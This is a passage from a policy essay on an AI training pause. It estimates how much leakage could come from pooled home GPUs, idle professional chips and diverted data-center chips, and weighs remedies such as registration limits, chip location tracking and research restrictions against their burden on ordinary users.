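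Pools would also get less help from companies, because companies that have stopped training have fewer new methods to publish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar effect for countries. In one scenario, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because this help fades as the gap closes. The 81% comes from the scenario's assumptions, not from measurement, but the mechanism should also apply to pools.

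The length of the pause matters more than any of these details. If algorithms improved threefold every year, the middle-case pools would have to wait

ln(6 × 10^26 ÷ 7 × 10^24) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4 years

before a one-year run could match Grok 4, and about six years before one could match a model with ten times the compute. Buterin's pause of one or two years would be over by then. The draft treaty could last for decades, and over that time leakage from home hardware would become a serious problem unless research slowed too.

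Starting from a strong model whose parameters are already public is faster than training from scratch. Epoch AI describes open models such as DeepSeek as not too far behind the best in quality. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, further training typically needs less than 1% of the original training compute. One percent of Grok 4's compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the middle-case pools could do in under a year. Much of the further training can be reinforcement learning, which suits scattered hardware.

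However, the largest open models are too big to fit on one consumer GPU. Barnett puts their parameters at about one terabyte, so just running one takes more than 40 cards with 24 gigabytes each. Two servers with eight H100s each can hold it, which makes this route more practical for owners of professional chips. Results so far are also discouraging. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although they could not tell whether scattered hardware or the training method was the cause.

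A small group with good professional hardware could plausibly make an open model somewhat better during a pause. To advance the frontier, it would have to start from a model very close to the frontier or find an unusually good training method. People could also get more from existing models without any training, for instance by running them longer on each problem, and limits on training runs would not prevent that.

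### Whether authorities would respond in time

Authorities would have less than two months from the start of training to stop the middle-case pools from passing 10^24 FLOP, but years to stop them from catching up with the frontier. An open project might recruit people for months before training starts, so officials who were watching could act early, but courts and international bodies are often slower.

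A late response can still fail, because stopping a run doesn't remove the copies of the model that participants may hold. Barnett describes verifying that a model has been deleted as an unsolved problem, and notes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If a dangerous model leaked, governments would have to control small machines they could previously ignore.

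Gan models two rival countries that pause AI development but continue to add chips, so that each one's compute doubles every six months. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it cheated two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips. In this example, the agreement is worth keeping for both sides until about month 19, or until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much.

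Those dates depend on assumed values and apply to governments with large data centers. A pool of home cards starts so far behind that its owners would need years for what takes Gan's follower months. But the amount of exempt hardware would also grow during a pause, since no proposal discussed here would stop sales of gaming cards.

The claim that authorities would act too slowly is therefore believable if the training limit is low. It is weak for volunteers trying to train a frontier model, and strongest for an organization that secretly holds thousands of data-center chips.

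### Three leaks that people often confuse

People who argue about leakage tend to treat home GPUs, idle professional chips and diverted data-center chips as one problem. Diverted chips are those that their owners have moved to or hidden in a small site, perhaps a former crypto mine or a warehouse, to avoid registration.

If 1% of the AI chips running at the end of 2025 escaped in this way, they would have the theoretical speed of 160,000 H100s. Divided among 10,000 sites with 16 chips each, they would train a very large model about a third as efficiently as a single cluster, by Epoch AI's rule for extra copies of a model. That leaves an effective capacity of about 53,000 H100s. In a year these could do the equivalent of

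53,000 × 396 trillion × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP

or slightly more than Grok 4 used.

| | Home GPUs | Idle professional chips | Diverted data-center chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective capacity, in H100s | 170 | 390 | 53,000 if 1% escape |
| Range of estimates | 10 to 18,000 | 15 to 13,000 | 5,300 or more if 0.1% escape |
| Owners who must agree | about 11,000 people | a few hundred, with one server each | possibly one |

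Home GPUs get the most attention but are probably the least serious of the three. Idle professional chips matter more relative to their number, because a few hundred cooperative owners could exceed the treaty's limit and work on large open models. On the evidence, though, diverted data-center chips are by far the most serious leak. A single AI company or government could own all the chips, pay the engineers and keep the work secret. A pause would also give the owners a motive, since they would have billions of dollars of idled equipment earning nothing.

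It is hard to say how many chips could disappear. Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and regulators would have little trouble finding most of that. Ownership of the rest is less clear. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch AI could attribute only 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It assigned 1.1 million to China in general and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

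Governments may be able to trace chips whose owners are missing from public data, because they could demand sellers' records that Epoch AI can't see. But those records may not help with smuggled chips, and Barnett warns that countries expecting a pause might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. Under these conditions, one percent of chips is a small share to lose track of.

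### Remedies and their burden on ordinary users

Lowering the registration limit would affect professional chips long before it affected gamers. At a limit of 4 H100-equivalents, every server with eight H100s would need to be registered, but a person could keep 18 RTX 5090s in one place without registering them if chips were counted by speed alone. At a limit of 1, the fifth RTX 5090 would require registration. A single gaming card would not be affected until the limit fell to about 0.2.

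The number of new registrations would be manageable. In the middle estimate, small groups of professional chips add up to about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or some 6,000 servers. Universities and small companies would have to fill in forms and sometimes admit inspectors. This would be a nuisance for a research group with one server, but a rule covering 150 million gaming PCs would be far more burdensome.

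Lower limits would work less well against people who hide their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argue that as the limit falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these to become impractical. Satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. But they add that governments that tracked every new chip from the factory would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. Their analysis leaves out consumer GPUs.

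A memory limit works in a similar way. The draft treaty sets one at 1,280 gigabytes, and halving it would restrict an unregistered site to eight H100s or 26 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each. Hardly any household has that many. But a tighter limit would not restrict a home pool, in which each site has only one or two cards, unless inspectors could show that the cards worked together. A very low limit would affect people who buy high-memory workstations for film editing or scientific work.

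Governments could also require former and active mining sites to register if their electricity supply exceeds a threshold. A threshold of one megawatt would cover mines that could power about 700 H100s or more, and the burden would fall on businesses that already deal with a utility company. Registration alone would have limited value, because an owner could replace mining machines with AI chips without using more electricity, and only an inspection would reveal the change. Anyone avoiding registration could also rent a different building.

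Tracking the chips themselves deals with diversion more directly. Barnett recommends requiring new AI chips to prove their location in order to work, because owners could switch off an optional tracker. A rule covering only data-center chips would not affect gamers. For everyone else, the main drawback is dependence on whoever runs the system, since a technical fault or a political decision could stop a hospital's or a company's computers. Governments would also need another way to find chips already in use. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on memory speed and the equipment that links chips inside a server, which would make any diverted chips less useful.

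Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. This would gradually shrink the stock of idle professional chips, but it has bigger drawbacks than the other measures on professional hardware. Universities would lose machines they control, and companies with confidential data would have to send it to someone else. It would also strengthen the five companies that already own most of the world's AI compute, whose share has grown from 63% in early 2024. Kryś and colleagues say that two of the main benefits of decentralized AI are that it protects against concentrated power and lets people train on private data without handing it over.

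Registering gaming cards would be the most intrusive remedy, and in the middle estimate it would deal with a pool equivalent to only 170 H100s. The case for a register would be stronger if algorithms improved so much that a few home cards could train a dangerous model. But Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible at that point, so the register might come too late to be useful.

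Restricting research would do more to sustain a long pause than registering home hardware. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months, and the draft treaty includes them. These restrictions would affect far fewer people than registration, because only a small group of researchers can advance the frontier. But they would limit what scientists may study and publish, and inspectors would have to question researchers about their work. They would also come too late to contain the methods that already make pooled training possible, since anyone can download the papers on DiLoCo and its successors.
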